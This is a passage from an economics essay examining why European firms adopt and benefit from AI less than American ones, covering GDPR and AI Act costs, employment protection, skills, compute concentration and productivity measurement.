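*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses the records of one of the largest cloud-computing companies, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet. The records include how much data each customer stored every month and how many hours of processor time it used. The sample contains about 37,000 steady customers, almost half of them European. It excludes firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, since the law would have covered only part of their data.

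They compared the change in European firms' use after the law took effect with the change among American firms in the same industry with similar initial use. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures the law's effect if use in the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, as it had in the two years before. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than the comparison predicts. In his slides on the AI gap, Demirer summarizes this as a 20% drop in European firms' IT use relative to American firms. Because these figures are relative to American firms, European use may still have grown.

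The shortfall was similar when the researchers excluded firms that used several cloud companies and so could have moved their data from one to another. It was also similar among start-ups, which seldom own servers. It remained when the researchers excluded firms that used the provider's web services, so cookie banners were not the whole cause.

To put a price on the law, the researchers modelled how firms combine data and computation:

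$$\ln\frac{D}{C} = a - \sigma\,\ln\frac{(1+\lambda)\,p_D}{p_C}$$

Here $D$ is data stored, $C$ is computation, $p_D$ and $p_C$ are their prices, and $a$ differs from firm to firm. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily firms replace data with computation when data becomes more expensive. The last unknown, $\lambda$, is the extra cost that the law adds to each unit of data through security measures, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

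Estimates of $\sigma$ based on changes in cloud prices range from 0.32 in manufacturing to 0.44 in software. At 0.4, a 10% rise in the relative cost of data lowers the ratio of data to computation by only about 4%. Because firms respond so weakly, even a moderate fall in the ratio implies a large increase in cost. The law made data an estimated 22% more expensive for the average firm and 28% more expensive for software firms. The increase was larger for small firms.

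Total production costs rose much less, by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Data accounts for 23% of what firms spend on storing and processing information, and information is a small part of their costs. Across the EU, the increase comes to about €18 billion a year.

Van Ark's growth rates imply that output per hour in the market economy grew about 15% more in the United States than in the euro area between 2018 and 2025. If every European firm had borne the same 0.6% as software firms, the law would account for about 4% of that difference. The estimate leaves out multinationals, the law's benefits to the public, and products that firms didn't develop because of it. Frey and Presidente, whose study appears in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), also found a modest effect, a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits.

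The cost could grow with AI. A firm that trains a system on its customers' records may spend a much larger share of its budget on data than firms did in 2020, in which case a 22% surcharge on data would raise its total costs by more. The surcharge matters less to a firm whose staff use a chatbot to rewrite their own prose.

### What the AI Act requires of firms that use AI

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on providers, the firms that develop AI systems, and some on deployers, the firms that use them. In an example from the European Commission, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider and a bank that uses the tool is a deployer.

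A deployer's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and certain AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the official text of these duties, the bank would have to follow the developer's instructions, have a competent, trained person oversee the system, and make sure that any data it supplies is relevant and representative. It would also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, stop using the system if it suspects a serious risk, and tell applicants that it uses such a system. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its own staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

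None of this applies to an employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a report. For ordinary office use, firms' main general duty has been to ensure that staff understand AI well enough. The EU weakened that duty in July 2026, and firms must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee a particular level. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The table is based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

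| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful uses; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment (previously August 2026) |
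| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these changes because, according to its preamble, the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden "heavier than expected". Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm briefing, explains that a developer that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the Act. Without them, each firm has to work out for itself what the law demands.

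The timing weakens the case that the AI Act caused Europe's slower uptake. Its high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the cost of complying with them cannot have caused a gap that surveys had already found in 2025. Firms could still have held back in anticipation of these duties, most likely in sensitive areas such as hiring. In the European Investment Bank's survey, European firms did lag in using AI for human resources, but they also lagged in marketing and customer service, which the high-risk rules mostly do not cover.

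Some AI products also reached Europe late. Regulation delayed most AI features there, according to Demirer's slides, which give no figures. Google opened its Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, to Americans and Britons in March 2023 and to users in the EU in July. A delay of a few months in 2023 is unlikely to explain much of a gap in 2026. Longer delays occurred before the EU had any such regulation. American shops adopted barcode scanners four to six years before European shops did, according to the slides, and video streaming began in the United States in 2007 but took five years to reach its first European country.

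### Which obstacles firms report

Eurostat's survey asks firms about eight obstacles to using AI, which Cette and colleagues sort into groups. Four concern a poor fit between AI and the firm: lack of expertise, poor data, incompatible equipment, or no use for AI. Nearly a fifth of firms reported obstacles of this kind. Nearly a tenth reported legal uncertainty, data protection worries or ethical doubts, and 4% reported cost.

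Between 2021 and 2025, reports of a lack of expertise grew faster than reports of any other obstacle. Legal uncertainty and worries about data security also increased considerably and ranked next in 2025. These increases partly reflect growing interest in AI, since a firm that has never considered using it has no reason to look into its legal risks. In the regressions, industries where more firms reported a poor fit used less AI. This relationship strengthened over time, while the relationship between legal or ethical concerns and AI use weakened.

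Not all surveys agree. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park et al., 2025) cites one in which German firms named regulation as the most important barrier to adopting AI. Managers may find it easier to blame the law than their own firm's lack of skills, so the Eurostat ranking is more informative. But the Eurostat ranking covers only Europe, so it cannot show whether American firms worry less about the law.

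### The IMF's estimate

Misch and colleagues, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), simulated how much regulation reduces Europe's gains from AI. Their model multiplies exposure, the share of work that AI could do or speed up, by the share of that work where using AI is profitable and by the resulting cost savings. Without regulation, AI raises TFP in 31 European countries by a cumulative 1.1% or so over five years in the model.

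They then halved exposure wherever one of three sets of rules might discourage AI. Data privacy laws, which affect information and communication, finance, and health and social care, reduce the gain by 10%. The AI Act reduces it by about 15%, as do national rules that reserve certain occupations for people with a licence or prescribed training. Together the three sets reduce it by well over 30%, somewhat less than their sum, presumably because some tasks fall under more than one set.

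The economists assumed the halving as a middle course between no effect and a complete block. Since the gain is proportional to exposure, cutting exposure by a quarter instead would halve the losses. For the AI Act, they also assumed that the duties on developers of the largest models discourage the use of AI for hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, even though those duties do not fall on the hospital.

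The estimate compares Europe with a hypothetical Europe without these rules, not with the United States. American states also license doctors, lawyers and electricians, and a federal law protects patients' records, so Europe's disadvantage relative to America must be smaller than 30% of the gain. Even the full 30% is only about 0.35% of output over five years, or 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, compared with a transatlantic gap in productivity growth of more than one point. If AI's gains are much larger than in the model, the loss grows in proportion.

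Licensing is largely absent from the debate but deserves more attention, because in this model it reduces the gains from AI as much as the AI Act does. Licensing rules are national and older than generative AI. The same economists conclude in *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) that the gains depend on deepening the single market as well as on adaptable regulation.

### The same rules in Denmark and Romania

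The GDPR and the AI Act apply across the EU, yet in 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. The share of firms using at least three AI technologies was above 20% in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland, and below 10% in France, Italy, Greece, Estonia and Latvia. EU law evidently does not prevent firms from adopting AI at rates similar to those in the United States, and it cannot explain why France trails Denmark.

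Wages explain some of the differences in AI adoption across Europe. Misch and colleagues find that wages are the main driver, because AI saves more money where labour is expensive. This explains low adoption in Romania better than in France, where wages are much closer to Danish levels but firms are less than half as likely as Danish firms to use three or more AI technologies.

Britain is another comparison because it kept the EU's data protection law after leaving but is not subject to the AI Act. A larger share of workers use AI in Britain than in any EU country in the worker survey, but they spend only about as much time using it as Swedish and Dutch workers do.

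American-owned firms in Europe also got more from their computers than other firms operating under the same laws. They were large multinationals, however, which can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. Their success shows that firms could use technology well under European rules, but those rules may still have been costly for small domestic firms.

Comparing countries under the same law also cannot show whether an EU-wide rule reduced AI use in every member state, because their ranking could stay the same. If EU law had cut use by a sixth everywhere, the rate without it would have been 50% in Denmark and 6% in Romania, a contrast much like today's. Only a comparison with firms outside the EU can detect such an effect. The cloud study made that comparison and found that European firms in software, services and manufacturing all cut back. No one can repeat it for generative AI,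 because the GDPR came first and there is no earlier period to compare.

In the worker survey, composition and employer encouragement together account for nearly all of the gap with the United States in most countries. Any common effect of EU rules would therefore have to work mainly through those two factors, for example by keeping firms small or by making managers afraid to recommend AI to their staff. Both are plausible, but no study has yet shown that either happens.

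Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, doubts that digital regulation is the main cause of Europe's lag. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she blames the fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failed entrepreneurs, and Europe's weaker record of attracting skilled migrants. The timing supports her view, since the productivity gap opened more than twenty years before the GDPR took effect. But she mainly addresses why Europe has produced so few large technology companies, not why its offices use less AI. Shallow capital markets, for example, hardly matter to a firm deciding whether to pay for a few chatbot subscriptions.

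Market fragmentation limits the growth of both the firms that sell technology and the firms that buy it. It is a regulatory problem that arises from having 27 sets of national rules, and EU law can reduce it. Before the GDPR, for example, each member state wrote the European directive on personal data into its own law, and the results differed from country to country. Repealing EU digital laws might therefore not lighten the burden on firms, because national governments could replace them with their own rules.

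## Do labour markets explain Europe's slower uptake?

Employment law is also mostly national, and in much of Europe it was strict long before computers spread. Employment protection, meaning the laws and agreements that make dismissing workers slow or costly, can affect the adoption of technology even when it does not mention technology. A firm that reorganises around new software does not know whether the new arrangement will work. If it fails, the firm has people in the wrong jobs, and the cost of moving or dismissing them adds to the cost of the attempt.

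### Why costly dismissal discourages risky projects

A firm can copy a successful reorganisation in every branch, so the gain can be very large. It can limit the loss from a failed one by shutting it down, but only if it can dismiss or move the staff cheaply. The economists Eric Bartelsman, Pieter Gautier and Joris de Wind, writing on the economics website VoxEU, give the example of business software such as SAP's, which requires a new organisational structure and has uncertain results.

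Suppose that an insurer can choose between an ambitious new claims system and a modest upgrade. Either would cost €2 million to set up and need 50 staff, whose pay comes to €250,000 a month. If the project fails, the insurer has to cut all 50 jobs. Its expected profit is

$$E = pG - I - (1-p)\,m\,W$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain from success, $I$ the set-up cost, $W$ the monthly pay of the staff, and $m$ the restructuring cost, measured in months of pay for each job cut. All the numbers are invented except the two values of $m$, 7 and 31 months, which Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, estimate for the United States and Germany.

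| Project | Chance of success | Gain if it succeeds | Expected profit at 7 months' pay | Expected profit at 31 months' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims system | 30% | €15.0m | €1.3m | −€2.9m |
| Modest upgrade | 90% | €3.2m | €0.7m | €0.1m |

At 7 months' pay, the ambitious system is the insurer's better choice. At 31 months, it loses money on average and the modest upgrade is better, even though the technology, its price and the customers are the same. The ambitious system stops being worth trying at about 14 months.

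The example exaggerates the penalty for firms that can find other work for the staff. An insurer would rather keep 50 people in fairly unproductive jobs than pay each of them 31 months' salary, but keeping them there also holds down productivity.

Dismissal costs can also delay the payoff from successful projects. If software let the insurer do the same work with 50 fewer people, the insurer would save €250,000 a month. Recovering the cost of cutting those jobs would take 7 months in one case and 31 months in the other.

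### Did employment protection hold back computers?

Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, built a model of a whole economy on this argument. Firms choose between a safe technology, with which every job produces the same, and a risky one, with which a job's output can rise or fall unpredictably. After a bad change, the firm either keeps the job or pays a firing cost $k$ to end it. It ends the job if

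$$J(x) < -k$$

where $x$ is how far the job's output lies above or below that of a safe job, and $J(x)$ is what the job is worth to the firm. The higher the firing cost, the worse a job has to be before the firm ends it. Firms therefore keep more unproductive jobs and, knowing this in advance, create fewer risky ones.

The simulations in the table come from the working-paper version, Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2011). They represent the arrival of new computer technology in the 1990s as a 50% increase in the spread of outcomes in the risky sector. Output per worker is measured relative to that of a safe job.

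| Cost of ending a job, in months of output | Output per worker before | Output per worker after | Rise | Share of jobs in the risky sector, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (about the American level) | 1.056 | 1.153 | 9% | 57%, 84% |
| 3 (low for Europe) | 1.040 | 1.084 | 4% | 57%, 62% |
| 7 (high for Europe) | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1% | 57%, 57% |

In the model, an economy with high firing costs produces about 2% less per worker than one with low firing costs before the new technology arrives, and about 10% less afterwards. The model can therefore explain why the gap opened in the 1990s even though European employment law had changed little. The same law reduced output per worker more once experiments offered larger gains.

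The simulated loss is close to the eight points that Europe lost against America between 1995 and 2004, but the match is partly luck. The economists inferred the American firing cost from the spread of productivity across firms, and the table compares long-run outcomes that an economy would take years to reach. The model also predicts far too many Americans in risky work. In the data, the industries the economists class as risky employed nearly 60% of American workers, compared with about half in the EU-15.

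American job figures support the premise that computers made business riskier. Between 1986–94 and 1995–2004, jobs created plus jobs destroyed rose from 17.5% to 23.1% of employment in industries that used ICT heavily, but only from 17.5% to 18.6% in the others.

To test the model's main prediction, Bartelsman and colleagues ranked 26 industries by how much productivity varied between firms, a sign of risk. They then compared each industry's share of hours worked from 1995 to 2005 in countries with stricter and looser laws. Where the law was one point looser on the OECD's index, roughly the difference between Germany and Belgium, the riskiest industry's share was 0.5 percentage points larger and the safest industry's was 0.5 points smaller. These are considerable differences, since the average share is under 4%. When the economists repeated the calculation with 1,200 random rankings of the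 industries, the effect from their own ranking was among the strongest 1%.

Shifts between industries cannot account for much of the transatlantic gap, however. Gordon and Sayed found that giving Europe the American mix of industries barely changed its productivity growth in those years. It matters more whether strict laws slowed growth within the risky industries, and Bartelsman and colleagues (2016) report that productivity did grow relatively slowly there. Conti and Sulis (2015), in *Human Capital, Employment Protection and Growth in Europe*, found a similar pattern in 14 EU countries. The growth lead of industries with highly educated workers over other industries was larger in countries with weaker employment protection. This effect was slightly stronger in manufacturing, but much of the gap with America opened in services.

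Bartelsman and colleagues offer another explanation for the success of American-owned sites in Britain. American companies may have brought over only the computer systems that had already worked at home, where failed experiments were cheap. In that case, the British sites were benefiting from American labour law. But this does not easily explain why the American advantage in returns to computers shrank by more than half once Bloom and colleagues accounted for people management.

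### What does a failed project cost?

Legally required severance pay is only part of the cost of cutting jobs. Firms also pay for delays, legal disputes and packages that persuade people to leave voluntarily. Coatanlem and Coste therefore used the costs that listed companies reported. They examined about 250 plans to cut at least 100 jobs and kept those whose staff costs they could separate from other costs and link mainly to one country. In 2024, for example, the German chipmaker Infineon announced 500 job cuts in Germany at a cost of €140 million, or €280,000 per job. That is about 50 months of the company's average salary.

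| Country | Restructuring cost, months of pay per job cut | Plans counted |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 |
| United States | 7 | 22 |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 |
| Britain | 18 | 13 |
| Germany | 31 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 17 |
| France | 38 | 15 |
| Italy | 52 | 16 |
| Spain | 63 | 12 |

Costs vary widely around the average within countries. In Spain, Vodafone's plan cost 157 months of pay per job, while the plan at Holaluz, a small energy company, cost 2 months. American technology companies typically paid 3 to 5 months.

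Several choices probably make the gap look wider than it is. Some Danish and Swedish companies reported no restructuring costs, and Coatanlem and Coste counted these as zero. American pay includes share options, which raises the salary figure and so lowers the number of months. Many Italian cases come from banks and former state utilities, where long-serving staff and strong unions raise the cost. In an earlier policy brief, *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), Coste and Coatanlem relied on business experience and assumed about 24 months for France and Italy and 30 for Germany. Both also campaign for looser job protection for high earners, and donors to Coste's foundation helped fund the research. Even so, 24 months is more than three times the American figure.

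Coatanlem and Coste use these costs to explain why Europe does so little research in technology and biotechnology. Business spending on this research ranges from 0.1% of GDP in Italy to 3% in Switzerland, where they estimate that cutting a job costs only 2.5 months of pay. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, whom Bartelsman and colleagues cite, found more patenting in countries with strict employment protection. Researchers who are hard to dismiss may be more willing to work on ideas that could fail. In any case, research spending goes toward inventing technology, and a retailer that adopts someone else's software faces a smaller risk than a company that spends years developing a new drug.

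### Did reforms bring less productive people into work?

Another labour-market explanation has little to do with technology. From the 1990s, European governments encouraged more people to work, for example by cutting taxes on labour and reforming unemployment benefits. If the new workers were less skilled than those already employed, average output per hour would grow more slowly even if nobody became less productive. Dew-Becker and Gordon (2012) develop this argument in *The Role of Labor-Market Changes in the Slowdown of European Productivity Growth*, stressing that productivity growth slowed most in the European countries where employment grew fastest.

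As an illustration, if 100 people each produce €50 an hour and 5 more join them who each produce €30, average output falls by about 2%, to €49 an hour. Spread over nine years, that lowers productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. For this to explain the EU-15's 0.9-point slowdown after 1995, employment would have to rise far more, or the new workers would have to be far less productive. The effect would be larger until firms invest, because more workers would share the same buildings and machines.

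Van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer concluded in 2008 that the entry of less productive workers into employment was a minor cause. Growth accounting measures workforce skills separately, and improvements in education and experience added about 0.3 points a year to European productivity growth before 1995 and about 0.2 afterwards. Gordon and Sayed later found that labour quality and capital other than ICT together contributed slightly more to productivity growth in Europe than in America between 1995 and 2005, so they cannot explain why Europe grew more slowly. Some of the new workers' lower productivity may not show up in data on education and age, and growth accounting would then count it as slower TFP growth. But this effect should have ended once employment stopped rising, and Europe has continued to fall behind.

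The two labour-market explanations have opposite implications for policy. If Dew-Becker and Gordon are right, loosening employment protection could bring more people into work, which would raise total output but lower average productivity at first. If Bartelsman and colleagues are right, the same change would raise productivity by making experiments cheaper. Both effects could occur in the same country, one after the other.

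### How big a gamble is AI?

Trying generative AI usually costs much less than installing a company-wide computer system, and a firm can cancel a chatbot subscription without dismissing anyone. According to *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* (2026), a summary of a survey by the German research institute ZEW, employees can start using these tools themselves, without the substantial investment that earlier technologies needed.

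Early adoption has been fast in Germany, where dismissal is expensive. The share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, and most of these workplaces relied on free tools (Friedrich and Kagerl 2026). Firms also drop AI projects without much difficulty. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 440 German companies in which 40 had abandoned an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 in human resources and 15 in procurement.

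But workers who start using AI on their own tend to use it lightly. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024 and found that 64% used AI at work, but only 20% used it often. (The 64% is much higher than the rate Bick and colleagues found because it includes even rare use of any program with AI in it, such as a translation tool.) Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced their main AI tool. Of that group, 45% used AI often, compared with 23% of other users. Those whose employer had introduced the tool also reported larger gains in speed, quality and output, even compared with colleagues in the same workplace.

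Employers may introduce tools where they are most useful, which would produce the same pattern. Even so, the results suggest that employment protection may have little effect on whether a clerk tries a chatbot, but more on whether the employer reorganises the clerk's department around one. This is consistent with the transatlantic gap, which is much wider in hours of use than in the share of workers who use AI at all, although employment protection is only one possible reason.

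### Works councils and experts

In Germany, employers often need to involve a works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing software that can monitor staff. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to check early whether a planned AI system requires this. Negotiations could slow adoption, but they could also make workers more willing to use the system.

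Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that about half of the works councils they interviewed took part in introducing new technology. In the other half, managers did not regularly involve the council, and disputes arose over how long pilots should last, how employers could monitor performance and who could use the data. Where councils took part, employees accepted AI more readily. The number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from 4 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while the share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%. The survey covered only companies with a works council and at least 50 employees, so it cannot show whether companies without a council adopt AI faster.

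Workers may also resist AI if it makes their expertise less valuable. Sadun argues that generative AI can change who counts as an expert and who should make decisions. Firms cannot easily reassign work when staff are costly to replace, so they depend more on the cooperation of the experts they have. A senior underwriter whose judgement AI can now approximate has reasons to find fault with it, and strict employment protection would make that underwriter harder to overrule. But strict protection could also reduce resistance, because people who cannot easily lose their jobs have less to fear from a tool that does part of their work.

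Skilled workers in Germany show little sign of general resistance to AI. Arntz and colleagues found that university graduates were about 25 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar employees with no qualification, and master craftspeople and technicians about 35 points more likely. Skilled workers may still welcome a tool they control but oppose a reorganisation that gives their work to someone else. No survey has yet measured whether this is more common in Europe than in America.

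### Do Americans simply have more skills?

Graduates are much more likely than other workers to use AI, so America's larger share of graduates should explain some of the gap. Bick and colleagues found a difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups. At that difference, a country with ten fewer graduates per hundred workers would have an adoption rate about 2.5 percentage points lower.

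Age, education and sex together account for only about 2 points of the 10.9-point gap in AI adoption between the United States and the six European countries. This understates the role of skills, because a country with more graduates can also have more programmers, consultants and analysts, and the calculation counts those jobs under occupation and industry. However, high AI use among German craftspeople and technicians suggests that a count of graduates misses part of Europe's skilled workforce.

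Skills shortages may also be easing for some firms. Half of the AI-using companies that Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed in 2025 had trouble recruiting qualified staff, significantly fewer than a year earlier. This drop may reflect a weaker German job market more than better training. Data protection and data quality remained the companies' biggest difficulties.

### Denmark, Sweden and Italy

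Denmark is the strongest example in favour of easy dismissal. Under its "flexicurity" model, employers can cut jobs cheaply, while the state supports people who lose them and helps them find new work. Denmark had the EU's highest share of firms using AI in 2025. Italy, where restructuring is among the most expensive, had the lowest rate of AI use in the worker survey.

Sweden fits less neatly because it has one of the EU's highest shares of firms using AI, yet its law is stricter on paper than Denmark's. Swedish employers need an objective reason to dismiss someone and must generally let their newest staff go first. Coatanlem and Coste still place Sweden among the flexible countries because large Swedish companies paid only about 10 months of salary per job cut. Either cutting jobs in Sweden is easier than the written law suggests, or the zeros in their sample make it look easier than it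 is. Differences in the mix of workers and jobs account for the whole gap between Swedish and American workers' use of AI, which leaves little for employment law to explain unless it affects that mix.

The Netherlands fits the theory less well. Its average restructuring cost is 31 months, the same as Germany's, but in 2025 Dutch firms were more likely than German ones to use AI, and Dutch workers used it for a larger share of their working hours. Temporary contracts may be part of the reason. About a third of Dutch workers have one, so a Dutch firm can staff an experiment with people it can let go cheaply. The cost per job in the Dutch plans also varied widely, from less than one month to 60.

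Italy has so many disadvantages that its low adoption is weak evidence about the effect of any one of them. Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that strict employment protection makes it harder to reward good performers and deal with poor ones, so the law may cause some of what looks like bad people management. American subsidiaries in Europe score well on management, which shows that good management is possible under these laws, though the laws may make it rarer.

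### Has AI changed employment yet?

If employment protection slows AI adoption because firms expect to cut or move staff, AI should already be changing employment where firms use it most, especially in the United States. Bick and colleagues compared AI use with employment changes across industries and found no clear link in Europe or the United States.

This makes the theory hard to test. If AI has not yet caused many job losses, firms have rarely had to pay the costs that supposedly deter them, so employment protection can have contributed to today's gap only if firms expect to pay those costs later. The missing link between adoption and job losses could also result from the theory being true, because European firms might be avoiding projects that would cut jobs and adopting ones that leave staffing alone. Industry totals can also hide dismissals that are offset by hiring. A bank that dismisses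 100 clerks and hires 100 analysts reports no change in employment, but it has paid the full cost of cutting 100 jobs.

German companies' plans for the time they save are just as ambiguous. Among the AI users that reported productivity gains to Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 82% used them to improve products and reduce errors, 70% to cut overtime and 40% to reduce staff. Companies could choose more than one answer. Managers may prefer better products to fewer staff, or they may have found dismissals too expensive. To tell which, researchers would need to follow jobs at similar firms before and after they adopt AI, in countries where dismissal is cheap and countries where it is expensive.

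## Does AI spread and pay off the way computers did?

Management, regulation and employment law can open an AI productivity gap only if AI raises productivity in much the same way as computers did. Computers raised productivity in three ways: countries made them, firms bought them, and firms reorganised around them. AI differs most in how firms buy it, because a worker can start using it before the employer has spent anything.

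### Who makes AI

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Europe's share is roughly 5%, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of Europe 2031's scenario exercise on the continent's future in AI. All the major AI data centres reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

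Models are more evenly matched, at least between America and China. According to The Next Web (2026), which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index, American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their total a year earlier. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. Neither of the two main rankings that Rama checked in October 2026 had a European model in its top 20.

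No region makes all of its own AI hardware. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so America's strength in hardware is in designing and running chips. China is trying to replace imported chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, the leading American designer.

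Electricity costs more than twice as much in Europe as in the United States, a serious handicap for anyone building a data centre in Europe. The price difference matters much less to a law office in Lyon, which pays the same for a chatbot wherever the model runs.

### Who keeps the income

Making computers brought the United States fast productivity growth in electrical machinery after 1995, but Europe lost more ground in the services that used computers. Most of today's gap may also lie outside the companies that make the technology. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce estimate, in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy*, that 13 American technology giants account for only about a fifth of the productivity gap between the United States and the EU, though they note that national accounts do not allow an exact comparison.

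How much AI adds to that fifth depends on what its makers can charge. Suppose that a European firm pays €30 a month for an employee's subscription and that the employee saves four hours, worth €40 each. The firm gains €160, of which €30 goes to the American supplier and €130 stays in Europe. If the firm could run a free, downloadable model for €5 a month instead, it would keep €155. Cheap models would help this firm a little, but a firm that uses no AI at all forgoes far more than the price of the subscription. (The numbers are invented, and a supplier whose model was far better than any other could charge much more.)

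Good models alone may not bring large incomes. Chinese companies' models were close behind American ones in quality, and anyone can download many of them, yet Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Selling mainly to customers in a poorer country may also explain part of the difference.

Free models still need computers to run on. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If competition pushes down the price of models, some of the income may move to the owners of data centres, most of them American, before it reaches users.

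Europe does better in applications, which are products built on other companies' models. In Stripe's payment data, American application firms earn about seven times as much as those in the EU, or five times as much after adjusting for the larger American economy. British firms earn about half as much as American ones relative to the size of each economy. These figures leave out companies that do not use Stripe, and American firms may be more likely to use it.

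### Adoption led by firms and by workers

Demirer distinguishes technologies that firms adopt from the top down from those that workers bring in themselves. When a firm leads adoption, managers set a budget, choose a product, connect it to the company's data and security systems, and give it to staff. Steam engines, electricity and mainframe computers arrived this way because only firms could afford them. Workers brought in personal computers themselves, along with spreadsheet programs such as VisiCalc and Lotus 1-2-3.

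Generative AI suits worker-led adoption even better than computers did, because a subscription needs no capital budget. Many of the obstacles that slowed European firms in the 1990s should therefore matter less, and the regional gap should be narrower.

Some evidence fits this prediction. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce report that the median EU country ranks 27th in the world for ChatGPT messages per person, while the United States ranks 51st. This ranking appears to contradict the worker survey, but it covers only one product and includes messages from students and hobbyists as well as workers, and the median gives Malta the same weight as Germany.

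Heavier use, where the transatlantic gap is widest, seems to depend more on the employer. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a version that companies buy and administer centrally. ChatGPT Enterprise's text output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output grew fourfold among firms that already had it in June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more.

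Among listed American companies, those that bought the product were larger and spent more, relative to their size, on research and on administration and selling. Economists often treat such spending as investment in a firm's knowledge and organisation. The researchers work for OpenAI, some as paid contractors, and could not see whether the other companies used a rival's product. Still, the companies that buy AI for their whole workforce resemble those that had the most to gain from computers. Worker-led adoption may let European firms start using AI at nearly the same time as American ones but not help them keep pace afterwards.

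### Early arrival, unequal use

Older technologies followed this pattern on a much larger scale. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies invented over two centuries, from the mechanised spindle to the internet, in up to 139 countries. It distinguishes between how long a technology takes to reach a country (the adoption lag) and how much the country uses it once it has arrived (the intensity of use).

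They could tell late arrival from less intensive use because use of a technology grows fast at first and then more steadily. If growth in a country's use is still slowing sharply, the technology arrived recently. If growth has steadied but the level remains low, the country uses the technology less intensively. Both estimates adjust for income, since richer countries buy more of almost everything.

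The average adoption lag fell from 130 years for spindles to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The table shows what the fitted trends imply for technologies invented in 1820 and 1980. "Western" here means Western Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere (Western = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
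| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55 |
| 1980 | 11 years | 15 years | 25 |

Newer technologies reached poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries used them relatively less. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends account for about 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Slow arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

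AI seems to continue this pattern. It reached most countries within months, yet people in the United States use Claude many times as much as people in India. That comparison doesn't adjust for income, so it overstates the gap as Comin and Mestieri define it. Their results also provide little direct evidence about differences between the United States and Western Europe, because they put both in their Western group. They do not try to explain why intensity of use differs.

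### The productivity J-curve

Intensive use requires reorganisation, an investment that statisticians mostly fail to record. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this distorts productivity figures. Take a hypothetical insurer whose 100 employees produce €10 million of output a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop handling claims and redesign the process. Output falls to €9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm is also creating a valuable new way of working. Two years later the ten are handling claims again and output is €11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 28% from its low point, but part of the rise is a return on an investment that never appeared in the accounts.

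The same error affects TFP. In simplified form,

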